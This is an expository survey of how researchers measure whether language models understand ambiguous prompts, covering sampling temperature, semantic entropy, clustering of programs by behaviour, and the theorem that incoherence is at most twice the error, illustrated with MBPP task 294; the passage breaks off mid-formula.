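# Prompt ambiguity, output consistency and the measurement of task understanding in language models

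## What an ambiguous prompt is, and what consistency and understanding mean

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts are underspecified, meaning that they fit more than one task because they are ambiguous, leave something out or contradict themselves. Each task that fits the prompt is a reading, and the reading the prompt's author had in mind is the intended task. To study how models handle underspecified prompts, researchers usually send the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Short programming tasks suit this work well because a computer can run each answer and check what it does.

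One such task is number 294 in MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 small Python exercises for testing models that write code, which Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The task is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, which is a list that mixes types such as integers, decimal numbers and text. Given the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, a programmer might want the largest number (7.5), the largest integer (5) or the text that comes last alphabetically ("pear"). Python has no rule for ranking text against numbers, so calling its built-in maximum function on this list causes an error.

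Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave this task repeatedly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On every trial the model wrote a function that returns the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The answers were consistent but all wrong, because the task's tests, which define what its author intended, require the largest integer.

The function is wrong only by the standard of what the task's author intended. Nothing in the phrase "maximum value" tells a programmer to ignore 7.5, and many people would have written the same function. A nearly identical task on a tutorial website, w3resource's *Python*, has a sample solution that ranks any integer above everything else. Its sample list contains two words and the integers 2 to 5, with no decimals, so the largest number is also the largest integer. Someone who checked a program against that list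 alone would not notice that the task has two readings.

Austin and colleagues tried to prevent ambiguity when they built MBPP. They told the crowdworkers who wrote the tasks to supply three tests with each description and to make it concrete enough that a person could write the code without asking for clarification. They still found descriptions that lacked detail or were "somewhat ambiguous", such as one asking for the number of squares in a rectangle, so they edited and pruned a subset down to 426 tasks. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, model performance rose from 63% to 79% after the editing. But the editors also fixed odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so the gain cannot be attributed to reduced ambiguity alone. The prompts also included the three tests, which can rule out a wrong reading that the single-sentence description alone would allow.

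### Why one prompt can give different answers

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A random draw picks the next token. That token joins the text, and the model computes new scores for the position after it. Temperature, written T, is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

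pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model has reached the line of task 294 that filters the list, and it has two possible next tokens. At temperature T = 1, the token that starts a check for any number has probability 0.8, and the token that starts a check for integers only has probability 0.2. (These figures are invented.) The probabilities become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the less likely token more probable, but never more probable than the other. Since later tokens depend on the one drawn, this draw can determine which reading of the task the finished program implements.

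A second common setting, top-P, removes the least likely tokens before one is drawn. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 leaves only A and B as candidates. This can exclude a rare reading of the prompt no matter how many samples are drawn. Richter and Papadakis used a temperature of 0.8, a usual choice for code. Output hardly varies at temperatures near zero, and its quality often drops at temperatures close to or above one.

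The same prompt often produces different texts even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to a Qwen3 model at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic to remove this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

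All of those texts matched for 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two wordings don't contradict each other. Counting distinct texts would badly overstate how much the model's answers disagree, so researchers compare answers by meaning, or programs by behaviour.

Experimenters are also losing control of temperature on some newer models. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and top-P among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same settings for Claude Sonnet 5. Experimenters can still send these models the same prompt repeatedly, but they can't choose how widely the models sample, which makes the results harder to compare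 with those from older models.

### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory prompts

Software engineers classified the flaws that descriptions can have long before language models wrote code. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used three of these categories to produce flawed variants of existing benchmark tasks. For example, MBPP task 10 originally reads "Write a function to get the n smallest items from a dataset."

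| Flaw | Definition | Variant of task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The description has more than one interpretation | "Write a function to select the smallest of a data group." |
| Incomplete | The description does not define a response for every kind of input and situation that can arise | "Write a function to get items from a dataset." |
| Contradictory | Some of the statements conflict | The original sentence, plus "but return one item only" |

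"The smallest of a data group" could mean one item or several. "Get items" leaves out which items and how many. No function can return both n items and only one unless n is one, so whoever writes code for a prompt with both requirements must drop one, and the reading depends on which one they drop.

The borders between these categories are soft. The ambiguous variant has lost its n, which makes it incomplete as well. Richter and Papadakis class task 294 as ambiguous, but one could just as well call it incomplete, since it omits the rule for comparing types. For most purposes the label matters less than the situation the flaws share, which they put in set notation. Let I(d) be the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of a description d, and P\* the program its author intends. The description is underspecified when P\* is only one of several members of I(d) that behave differently.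 (With a contradictory description the set has to include programs that ignore one of the demands, because no program meets them all.)

The table's definition of incompleteness needs a further limit. Taken literally, it covers nearly every prompt, since hardly anyone says what should happen with every malformed input. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers, too, have always relied on sparse manuals and unwritten assumptions when using other people's libraries. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, limit incompleteness to missing "essential requirements", those whose omission leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Their example is a prompt for a travel adviser that sets the role and the tone and forbids bookings, but never mentions visas. That omission matters because a traveller without the right visa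 could be turned away at the border. Deciding which requirements are essential still takes judgement, and in their experiments a requirement counted if at least one of three annotators thought it important.

### Clear questions with several right answers

A request can also draw different answers even when it is clear. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. A camel and a scorpion are both correct answers, so the person asking has no reason to complain if the animal is different each time.

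If someone removes a name from a question, so that nobody can tell which person or event it concerns, answers may differ because each assumes a different name. At most one of them is what the user wanted. Answers can also vary when a question is clear and has a single right answer that the model does not know. Goloburda and colleagues distinguish these cases because each calls for a different response. When the question asks for a desert animal, any correct answer is fine, or a list of them. When a name is missing, the model should ask for clarification, and when it does not know the answer, it should look it up or decline to give one.

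Goloburda and colleagues cite earlier evidence that as the number of valid answers grows, a model's top answer becomes less probable, while the combined probability of the valid answers stays about the same. Repeatedly sampling the desert question will therefore produce many different animals, and a method that treats disagreement as uncertainty will rate the model as uncertain. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which a better model would remove. Varied answers alone do not show which kind is present.

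### Consistency across samples, rewordings and model versions

Consistency means agreement in meaning or behaviour among answers, but studies differ in what they hold fixed. The Claude result on task 294 concerns repeated samples from one model given one prompt. Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when all sampled answers to an underspecified prompt mean the same thing, and detrimental collapse when that shared answer also fails the intended task.

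Consistency across rewordings means that outputs agree when the prompt changes but the task does not. Yang and colleagues measured something related. They collected 20 requirements for each of three applications, wrote prompts that each stated ten of an application's 20, and checked how often the outputs of three models met each requirement, stated or unstated. The success rate's standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When they controlled for requirements that conflict with each other, the gap widened, with 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Their prompts differed in content as well as phrasing, so this is a harsher test than paraphrasing, but it is close to what happens when a developer keeps editing a long prompt.

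A company can also replace the model while the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 with the same prompts. For unstated requirements, the success rate fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost double the share for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it.

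Good results on one of these measures are weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, a model can return the same program in all ten samples, while its successor consistently returns a different one. Sampling only one of the models would not reveal this difference.

### From the answers to the prompt, and to understanding

"Understanding" has a weak and a strong sense in this literature. In the weak sense, a model understood the task if its answer does what the author intended, as hidden tests or reference answers define it. In the strong sense, the model must also have registered the other readings, so that it could have asked about them or at least stated which one it chose. A model whose default happens to match the intended reading understands only in the weak sense. If Claude had defaulted to returning the largest integer, it would have passed task 294, still without mentioning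 the alternatives. Sampled programs cannot show whether a model understood in the strong sense because, as Richter and Papadakis concede, it may consider several readings internally and express only one.

Richter and Papadakis call it a "natural expectation" that an underspecified prompt will produce divergent answers. If a description fits several programs, the training data presumably contained text leading to each of them, so the model's probabilities should spread over them and repeated sampling should produce them. Some tools depend on this. ClarifyGPT, for instance, samples several programs and asks the user a question only if they behave differently. But a model may not divide its probability evenly. A reading with a 5% chance per answer has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten answers.

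The other inference is that a model has understood the task correctly if its answers agree. Programs can be wrong in many ways and tend to fail on different inputs, while correct programs all behave alike, so a large group of matching answers seems to be evidence of correctness. Voting methods use this reasoning when they return the most common answer, and Richter and Papadakis cite work by Sharma and David in which fewer distinct behaviours were associated with a higher chance of correct code. But the argument depends on the answers being independent. Ten samples from one model share the same training and defaults, and may agree for that reason alone.

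The second inference also depends on the first. If unclear prompts always produced divergent answers, matching answers would prove that the prompt was clear, and only ordinary mistakes would remain a concern. If unclear prompts can produce matching answers, then agreement could mean that the model did a clear task well, did a clear task badly, or silently settled on one reading of an unclear task. It settled on one reading in this way with number 294 and, by Richter and Papadakis's count, did so with the wrong result on more than a tenth of the MBPP tasks they tried in the original wording.

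## How differences in meaning between answers are measured

To find out whether ten answers agree, a researcher needs a rule for when two count as the same. Comparing the wording is too strict, as the two names for Feynman's birthplace showed. For answers in ordinary language, a popular approach is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. When the answers are programs, researchers can run them and compare what they do.

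### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy because older measures treated every distinct text as a distinct answer. Their method samples several answers to one prompt, usually ten, and sorts them into semantic clusters by testing for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers share a cluster only if each entails the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so these two would go into separate clusters. The test attaches the question to both answers, because an answer such as "Paris" makes no claim without it.

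Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, to judge whether answers had the same meaning. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches. With ten answers, it rarely needs to test all 45 possible pairs.

The last step is to compute the entropy. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a cluster, p(c), is the sum over all the answers in it. Semantic entropy is then

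SE = − Σ p(c) log p(c)

with the sum running over clusters. In an illustration from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94. Merging the first two into one cluster with probability 0.9 lowers it to 0.33. (These figures use natural logarithms.)

Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore proposed a discrete version that replaces p(c) with the share of sampled answers in each cluster. Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits,

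SE = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ten answers in a single cluster would give zero bits, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

Both papers tested how well the measure predicts wrong answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy computed over texts. This is good evidence for grouping answers by meaning, but much weaker evidence that the measure can detect an underspecified prompt, because the tests used factual questions and elementary maths problems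 and marked answers right or wrong against reference answers.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different parts of the life without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. This kept differences in the order and selection of facts from counting as disagreement.

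### Grouping programs by running them

For code, researchers can run the programs instead of testing for entailment. In the notation of Richter and Papadakis, programs P and P′ belong to the same cluster if P(x) = P′(x) for every input x in a shared set of test inputs T. Two programs can therefore use different algorithms and variable names and still belong to the same cluster.

The result depends heavily on T, though. Some of the programs sampled for task 294 might return the largest number and others the largest integer. If T contains only lists without decimals, like the one on the tutorial website, these programs will all give the same outputs and end up in one cluster.

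Entropy can be computed from the share of programs in each cluster, but studies of code often report incoherence, which is the probability that two programs sampled for the same description give different outputs on a sampled input. If ten programs form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, then 27 of their 45 pairs contain programs from different clusters. Incoherence is 60% (27/45) if programs from different clusters disagree on every input and 6% if they disagree on only one input in ten, but the entropy is 1.30 bits in both cases. A low incoherence can therefore mean either that nearly all the programs behave alike or that they split into sizeable groups that differ only on unusual inputs.

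Checking whether a model settles on a single behaviour does not require finding every cluster. Richter and Papadakis draw programs one at a time, compare each with those already seen, and stop when a second cluster appears or after a fixed budget of k samples. If there were three clusters with true shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, this procedure would stop after about three programs on average. If all k programs agree, their agreement puts an upper bound on the chance that the next program behaves differently. Stopping early leaves the sizes of the clusters unknown.

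Unlike benchmarks, ordinary requests don't come with test inputs, so a practical tool has to generate them. Richter and Papadakis describe a common two-stage method. A language model first reads the task description and writes seed inputs, covering typical cases, boundary values and odd cases that the description suggests. A program then mutates the seeds while keeping their types. It changes an integer's sign or sets it to a boundary value, varies the length and contents of a list, or alters part of a string.

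Both stages have a weakness when the description is underspecified. The model that writes the seeds works from the same unclear text as the model that writes the code, and may well interpret it the same way. Mutation adds variety, but if the seed lists for task 294 contain only integers and words, type-preserving changes would probably never introduce the decimal that matters.

Richter and Papadakis measured the effect of this by replacing the benchmarks' own inputs with 1,000 generated ones. On most of the underspecified benchmarks, the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to collapse onto a wrong answer rose by a relative 3% to 14%, because the generated inputs missed some real differences between programs. On underspecified problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition tasks, the share fell by about half, which Richter and Papadakis attribute to the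 generated inputs better matching the model's own understanding of the task. Extra inputs can also reveal differences that hardly matter, such as how two programs handle a malformed list that no user would send.

### Counts, embeddings and graphs

The simplest alternative to entropy is to count the clusters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 distinct answers among ten samples when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting whether the model was right, close to semantic entropy's 0.83. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the gap was wider, at 0.66 against 0.77. Counting ignores how answers divide between the clusters. Splits of 6, 3, 1 and 8, 1, 1 both have three clusters, but the second is closer to agreement and has a lower entropy, at 0.92 bits. However, a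 count of distinct answers is easier to interpret than an entropy in bits.

Clustering can also work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. A clustering program groups answers whose embeddings lie within a chosen radius of each other. This takes less computation than having a model judge pairs of answers, because the model processes each answer only once. But similarity is a poor sign that two answers mean the same thing. For example, "return the largest number" and "return the largest integer" are similar sentences, but they ask for different programs.

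*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with a human annotator's groupings. The comparison used 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions that have several correct answers. On questions where the answers differed in meaning, the entailment judges agreed with the annotator on 84% to 85% of pairs. Embeddings agreed on 82% with the smallest radius tested, but on only 66% when the radius was tripled. Embedding distance can therefore work if someone has labelled enough answers to choose the radius.

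Graph-based measures account for partial matches between answers. They treat the answers as points and connect each pair with a line weighted by how strongly the two entail each other. One such measure, which McCabe and colleagues take from Lin, Trivedi and Sun, extends the count of clusters to fractional values. It is the sum of max(0, 1 − λᵢ) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix derived from the weights. If the answers form three groups with full entailment inside each and none between them, the sum is 3. Two answers that entail each other with a strength of 0.5 count as about 1.33 meanings, assuming that each fully entails itself.

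Kernel Language Entropy, another graph measure, gives more weight to a pair of answers judged neutral than to a pair judged contradictory. "It launched in 1998" and "It launched in the autumn" therefore count as closer than two answers that cannot both be true, whereas ordinary clustering would separate the two answers in either pair. A related measure, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), combines the similarities between all pairs of answers without clustering them.

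The added detail seems to help somewhat. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how well they flagged wrong answers. The fractional count and Kernel Language Entropy were among the three that could plausibly rank first, and standard semantic entropy ranked lower. The models that answered the questions all had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may not hold for the largest models.

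### Sensitivity and consistency across rewordings

The measures described so far compare samples drawn for one fixed prompt. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures that compare a model's answers across rewordings of an instruction. Both apply to classification, in which a model assigns each text to one of C classes. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 changed its prediction after a slight edit to the definition of a class.

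Sensitivity indicates whether predictions for a text change across rewordings. Let p(y|x) be the average probability, over all the rewordings, that the model assigns text x to class y. Then

S(x) = − Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C

Dividing by ln C keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose there are six classes, and the model labels a question "person" under 24 of 30 rewordings and "entity" under the other 6. Its sensitivity is about 0.28. If the label never changed, sensitivity would be 0, even if the label were wrong.

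Consistency, in this more specific sense, compares two texts x and x′ that belong to the same class:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

If a second question about a person gets the answer "person" under 15 rewordings and "entity" under another 15, its consistency with the first question is 0.7. Unlike sensitivity, consistency can't be measured without correct labels, because they show which questions have the same label and should be compared.

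Sensitivity and consistency are most useful when read together. If sensitivity is well above zero and consistency is high, rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout a class, and a better prompt might fix them. If consistency is low, the same rewording affects similar texts in different ways, which suggests that the problem is the model. Errica and colleagues found examples of both patterns. Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.157 with a simple prompt on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Adding one worked example per class reduced this to 0.048 and raised the F1 score, a measure of correct classification, from 0.569 to 0.818. On a seven-class set of scientific texts, sensitivity was 0.043 and consistency was 0.479. Rewording barely changed those predictions, and adding examples did not improve the score.

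These experiments used temperature zero, which removes most of the variation from sampling. However, the rewordings may not have preserved the task. Errica and colleagues had language models write them, with instructions to keep the meaning. This is hard to guarantee for an underspecified instruction, since a paraphrase may rule out one of the readings. A changed prediction could then be the right response to a different task.

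### Clusters that ten samples miss

A sample of ten answers will often miss rare meanings, so entropy calculated from it is too low on average. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common one, the third is a third as likely, and so on. Even with only five meanings, the rarest should appear less than once in ten answers on average.

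Their correction is based on a method used in ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. Let n be the number of answers, k the number of clusters and f₁ the number of clusters with a single member. The Good–Turing method estimates that the sample covers a fraction 1 − f₁/n of what the model might produce. Dividing k by this fraction gives an estimate of kn/(n − f₁) clusters in total. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this is 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.33. The table shows other ways ten answers might divide.

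| Cluster sizes | Clusters seen | Semantic entropy (bits) | Estimated total clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 3.75 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 1.30 | 3.33 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.69 | 5 |
| Ten clusters of 1 | 10 | 3.32 | Undefined |

The same idea can correct the entropy. A formula by Chao and Shen multiplies each cluster's share by the estimated coverage, here 0.9, and gives extra weight to clusters that a sample of ten could easily have missed. This raises the entropy of the 6, 3, 1 split from 1.30 to about 1.53 bits. McCabe and colleagues combined Good–Turing with the fractional count from the graph method, which also supplies a value when all ten answers differ. They used the entropy from 100 samples as the best available estimate of the true value. Their version came closer to it than the uncorrected formula did for all five models on all four question sets.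 On biomedical questions answered by Gemma 2, for example, the mean squared error fell from 1.64 to 0.78.

The correction can overestimate entropy. On three questions, Gemma 3 gave a rare second answer early on, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a more elaborate version of this estimate to work out how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, removed invalid names, and counted two names as one theorem if they led to the same reference page. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). A ranking of models by variety can therefore depend on whether one counts observed or estimated clusters. Estimates from ten answers are unlikely to be nearly as precise, since Li and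 colleagues had hundreds of thousands of items to extrapolate from.

The top row of the table is the most important one for underspecified prompts. Good–Turing uses rare clusters in the sample to infer clusters that did not appear, so when all ten answers fall in one cluster and there are no singletons, it estimates that no other clusters exist. The remedy is to draw more samples. When Richter and Papadakis gave Qwen3-32B ambiguous versions of MBPP tasks, it showed a single behaviour on 73.0% of them after ten samples but on only 23.8% after 25. The drop was much smaller for the other two models, from 59.8% to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 50.3% to 43.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. How much a small sample misses evidently varies a lot between models.

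### Answers in the wrong cluster

An entailment judge can also make mistakes, and with only ten answers, one mistake can change the entropy noticeably. If the judge wrongly separates one answer from the cluster of six, the cluster sizes become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.69 bits. If it wrongly merges the answer that was alone in its cluster into the cluster of six, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits.

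Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled samples from each question set. It was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples. But when they raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and only 61 of the 100 verdicts they checked were correct. A manual check is therefore informative only if the labelled answers come from the same model and settings as the experiment.

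The data from McCabe and colleagues show false splits more directly. For some questions, the annotator put all the answers in one cluster, so every pair should have matched. The judge based on GPT-4o-mini still separated about 20% of these pairs, and a newer version of DeBERTa separated 11%. Such splits could make a perfectly consistent model look undecided. They also push entropy in the opposite direction from missing clusters, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but this can't be relied on because nothing makes them the same size.

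Some errors come from the clustering rule. If answer A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A should mean the same as C. But a judge may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Because the procedure compares new answers only with a cluster's first member, starting from B would then give one cluster and starting from A would give two. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, though they rarely saw doubtful cases when they inspected the clusters.

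In other cases, whether answers should count as different depends more on what they are for than on accuracy. The launch dates used earlier to explain entailment come from a question Farquhar and colleagues asked about BSkyB's digital television service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method split them and flagged the answer as unreliable, although all of them were compatible with the reference answer, 1998. For someone preparing a legal timeline, the split might be right. A general-purpose judge cannot determine which differences matter to the person who wrote the prompt, and when a prompt is underspecified, that is often what is in dispute.

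### Thresholds and the meaning of zero

A tool that uses any of these measures to decide when to ask for clarification or flag an answer needs a threshold for how much disagreement is too much. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so computing it doesn't require choosing one.

The strictness of a semantic entropy threshold depends on how many answers are sampled. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) looked for models that respond to sensitive political and social topics with unusual uniformity and that disagree with other models. They sampled six answers per prompt and required a semantic entropy of at most 0.3. With six answers, the smallest entropy above zero comes from a split of 5 and 1, which gives 0.45 with natural logarithms or 0.65 bits. The threshold therefore requires all six answers to agree in meaning, and all twelve cases in their main results have an entropy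 of zero. With twenty answers, the same threshold would allow one to differ.

Min and colleagues then combined uniformity and disagreement with other models into a score out of 100, giving uniformity a weight of 0.4, and reported the twelve cases that scored at least 85. The number of cases depends partly on these settings. Three of the twelve scored exactly 85, and with a weight of 0.3 they would have scored 82.5 and been left out. The cases may still deserve attention, and Min and colleagues present them only as candidates for human review.

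Even a well-chosen threshold cannot show why answers differ. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) point out that underspecified prompts, random sampling and ambiguous wording all contribute to the same measured uncertainty, and methods for separating these sources succeed only in part.

Semantic entropy is zero when all sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some question sets, the shared answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed. Because all the questions with agreement get the same score, semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones among them, and its AUROC there is exactly 0.5.

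Ma and colleagues propose using the scores that a model computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so two candidate tokens with scores of 10 and 8 get the same probabilities, about 0.88 and 0.12, as two with scores of 2 and 0. They argue that the discarded size of the scores indicates how much relevant training the model has had, and they average it over the tokens of the agreeing answers. On questions whose answers all fell into one cluster, this raised the AUROC from 0.5 to between 0.59 and 0.67 for two models on two question sets.

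That is a modest improvement, and it requires access to raw scores, which many commercial services do not provide. It also helps more with missing knowledge than with misread instructions. A model may have seen thousands of functions that return the largest number in a list, and could write one with high scores throughout even though the intended solution to task 294 returns the largest integer.

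## What theory says agreement and disagreement can show

Disagreement among a model's answers can prove that it makes mistakes on a task, while agreement is only statistical evidence that it doesn't. If a programming task has one correct program and two sampled programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. If their outputs match, both may be right or both may be wrong in the same way. Both inferences assume that the task has a single correct answer, and an underspecified prompt may not have one.

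### Incoherence is at most twice the error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned the point about disagreement into a theorem. It connects incoherence, the chance that two sampled programs disagree on an input, with error, the chance that one sampled program disagrees with the correct program P\*:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

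To prove it, draw two programs P₁ and P₂ and an input x. If P₁(x) and P₂(x) differ, they cannot both equal P\*(x), so at least one of the programs is wrong on x. A disagreement is therefore no more probable than the event that P₁ or P₂ is wrong, and the probability of that event is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities:

Pr(P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x)) ≤ Pr(P₁(x) ≠ P\*(x)) + Pr(P₂(x) ≠ P\*(x))

The left side is the incoherence. Each term on the right is the error, because the same model generates both programs from the same description.

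A user can measure incoherence without P\*, and so can work out a minimum error even with no tests or reference solution. Suppose a model writes three kinds of program with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and programs of different kinds disagree on every input. The incoherence is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 54%, so the error is at least half of that, 27%. The actual error is 40% if the most common kind is correct, 90% if the rarest is, and 100% if none is.

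The theorem sets no upper limit on the error. A model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of zero and may have an error of 100%. Claude's programs for task 294 behaved like this on lists whose largest number is a decimal.

### Disagreement as an error detector in 16 models

Valentin and colleagues measured how many errors disagreement reveals in practice. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in the edited version of MBPP and in HumanEval (OpenAI's set of 164 hand-written Python tasks). They then ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. A task counted as wrong if any program's output differed from the reference solution's, and as detected if any two programs disagreed. Averaged over the models, disagreement revealed 69% of the wrong tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. There were no false positives, as the theorem guarantees when correctness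 is defined as matching the reference solution.

Under this generous definition, a task with nine correct programs and one faulty one counts as detected, even though the disagreement alone does not show which program to discard.

When all ten programs agreed, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement was some evidence of correctness, but the error on MBPP was still almost two-thirds of the average over all tasks. The detection rate also varied a lot between models, as these MBPP results show.

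| Model | Error | Incoherence | Wrong tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 29.8% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.4% | 13.3% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 11.2% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.2% | 5.8% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.9% | 4.5% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made only slightly fewer errors on these tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, but its programs disagreed with each other about a third as often. On HumanEval its error was 6%, against 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet disagreement revealed only 28% of the tasks it got wrong. If newer models are similarly consistent, the average detection rates of 69% and 66% are too high for them.

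Sampling more programs, or more varied ones, detects more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks the model got wrong, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%, though some models ignore the temperature setting. Increasing the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%.

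Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks on which a model's programs never disagreed with each other. This ranking was close to one by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they conclude that benchmarks could do without reference solutions. That seems risky, because a model could climb such a ranking just by producing more uniform programs.

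### When programs that disagree both fit the description

The proof assumes that every description has only one correct program, although Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmark descriptions may be ambiguous.

Suppose a model answers task 294 half the time with a function that returns the largest number and half the time with one that returns the largest integer. On the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, two samples have a 50% chance of disagreeing. The error is also 50% if we judge the programs by what the task's author intended, so the inequality holds. If we judge them by the description alone, neither program is wrong, so the error is zero and the inequality fails. The inequality can fail when a task has more than one acceptable output, because two different outputs can then both be correct. This can happen even with a perfectly clear task, such as "return any prime number above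 100".

Programs can't always be compared with what the prompt's writer intended, because the writer may not have decided every detail. For example, a request for the n-th term of a sequence may leave open whether n starts at zero or one, and the writer may never have thought about it. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 tasks around such open decisions. Each task has two reference programs that differ only in the decision, and both fit the description. Mitsui argues that such decisions have "no correct answer until a person supplies one", so hidden tests would impose a standard that the task lacks.

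Disagreement can therefore mean that the model made a mistake or that the prompt allows several readings. Valentin and colleagues treat it as a sign of error, while ClarifyGPT treats it as a sign of an underspecified prompt. The measurement is the same in both cases, so someone has to compare the programs with the description to find out which explanation is right.

### How many matching answers rule out other behaviour

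When all sampled programs agree, the model may still behave differently on the next attempt. Suppose each new program has a probability ε of falling outside the cluster seen so far. The chance that k independent samples all stay inside it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below a chosen level δ, one needs

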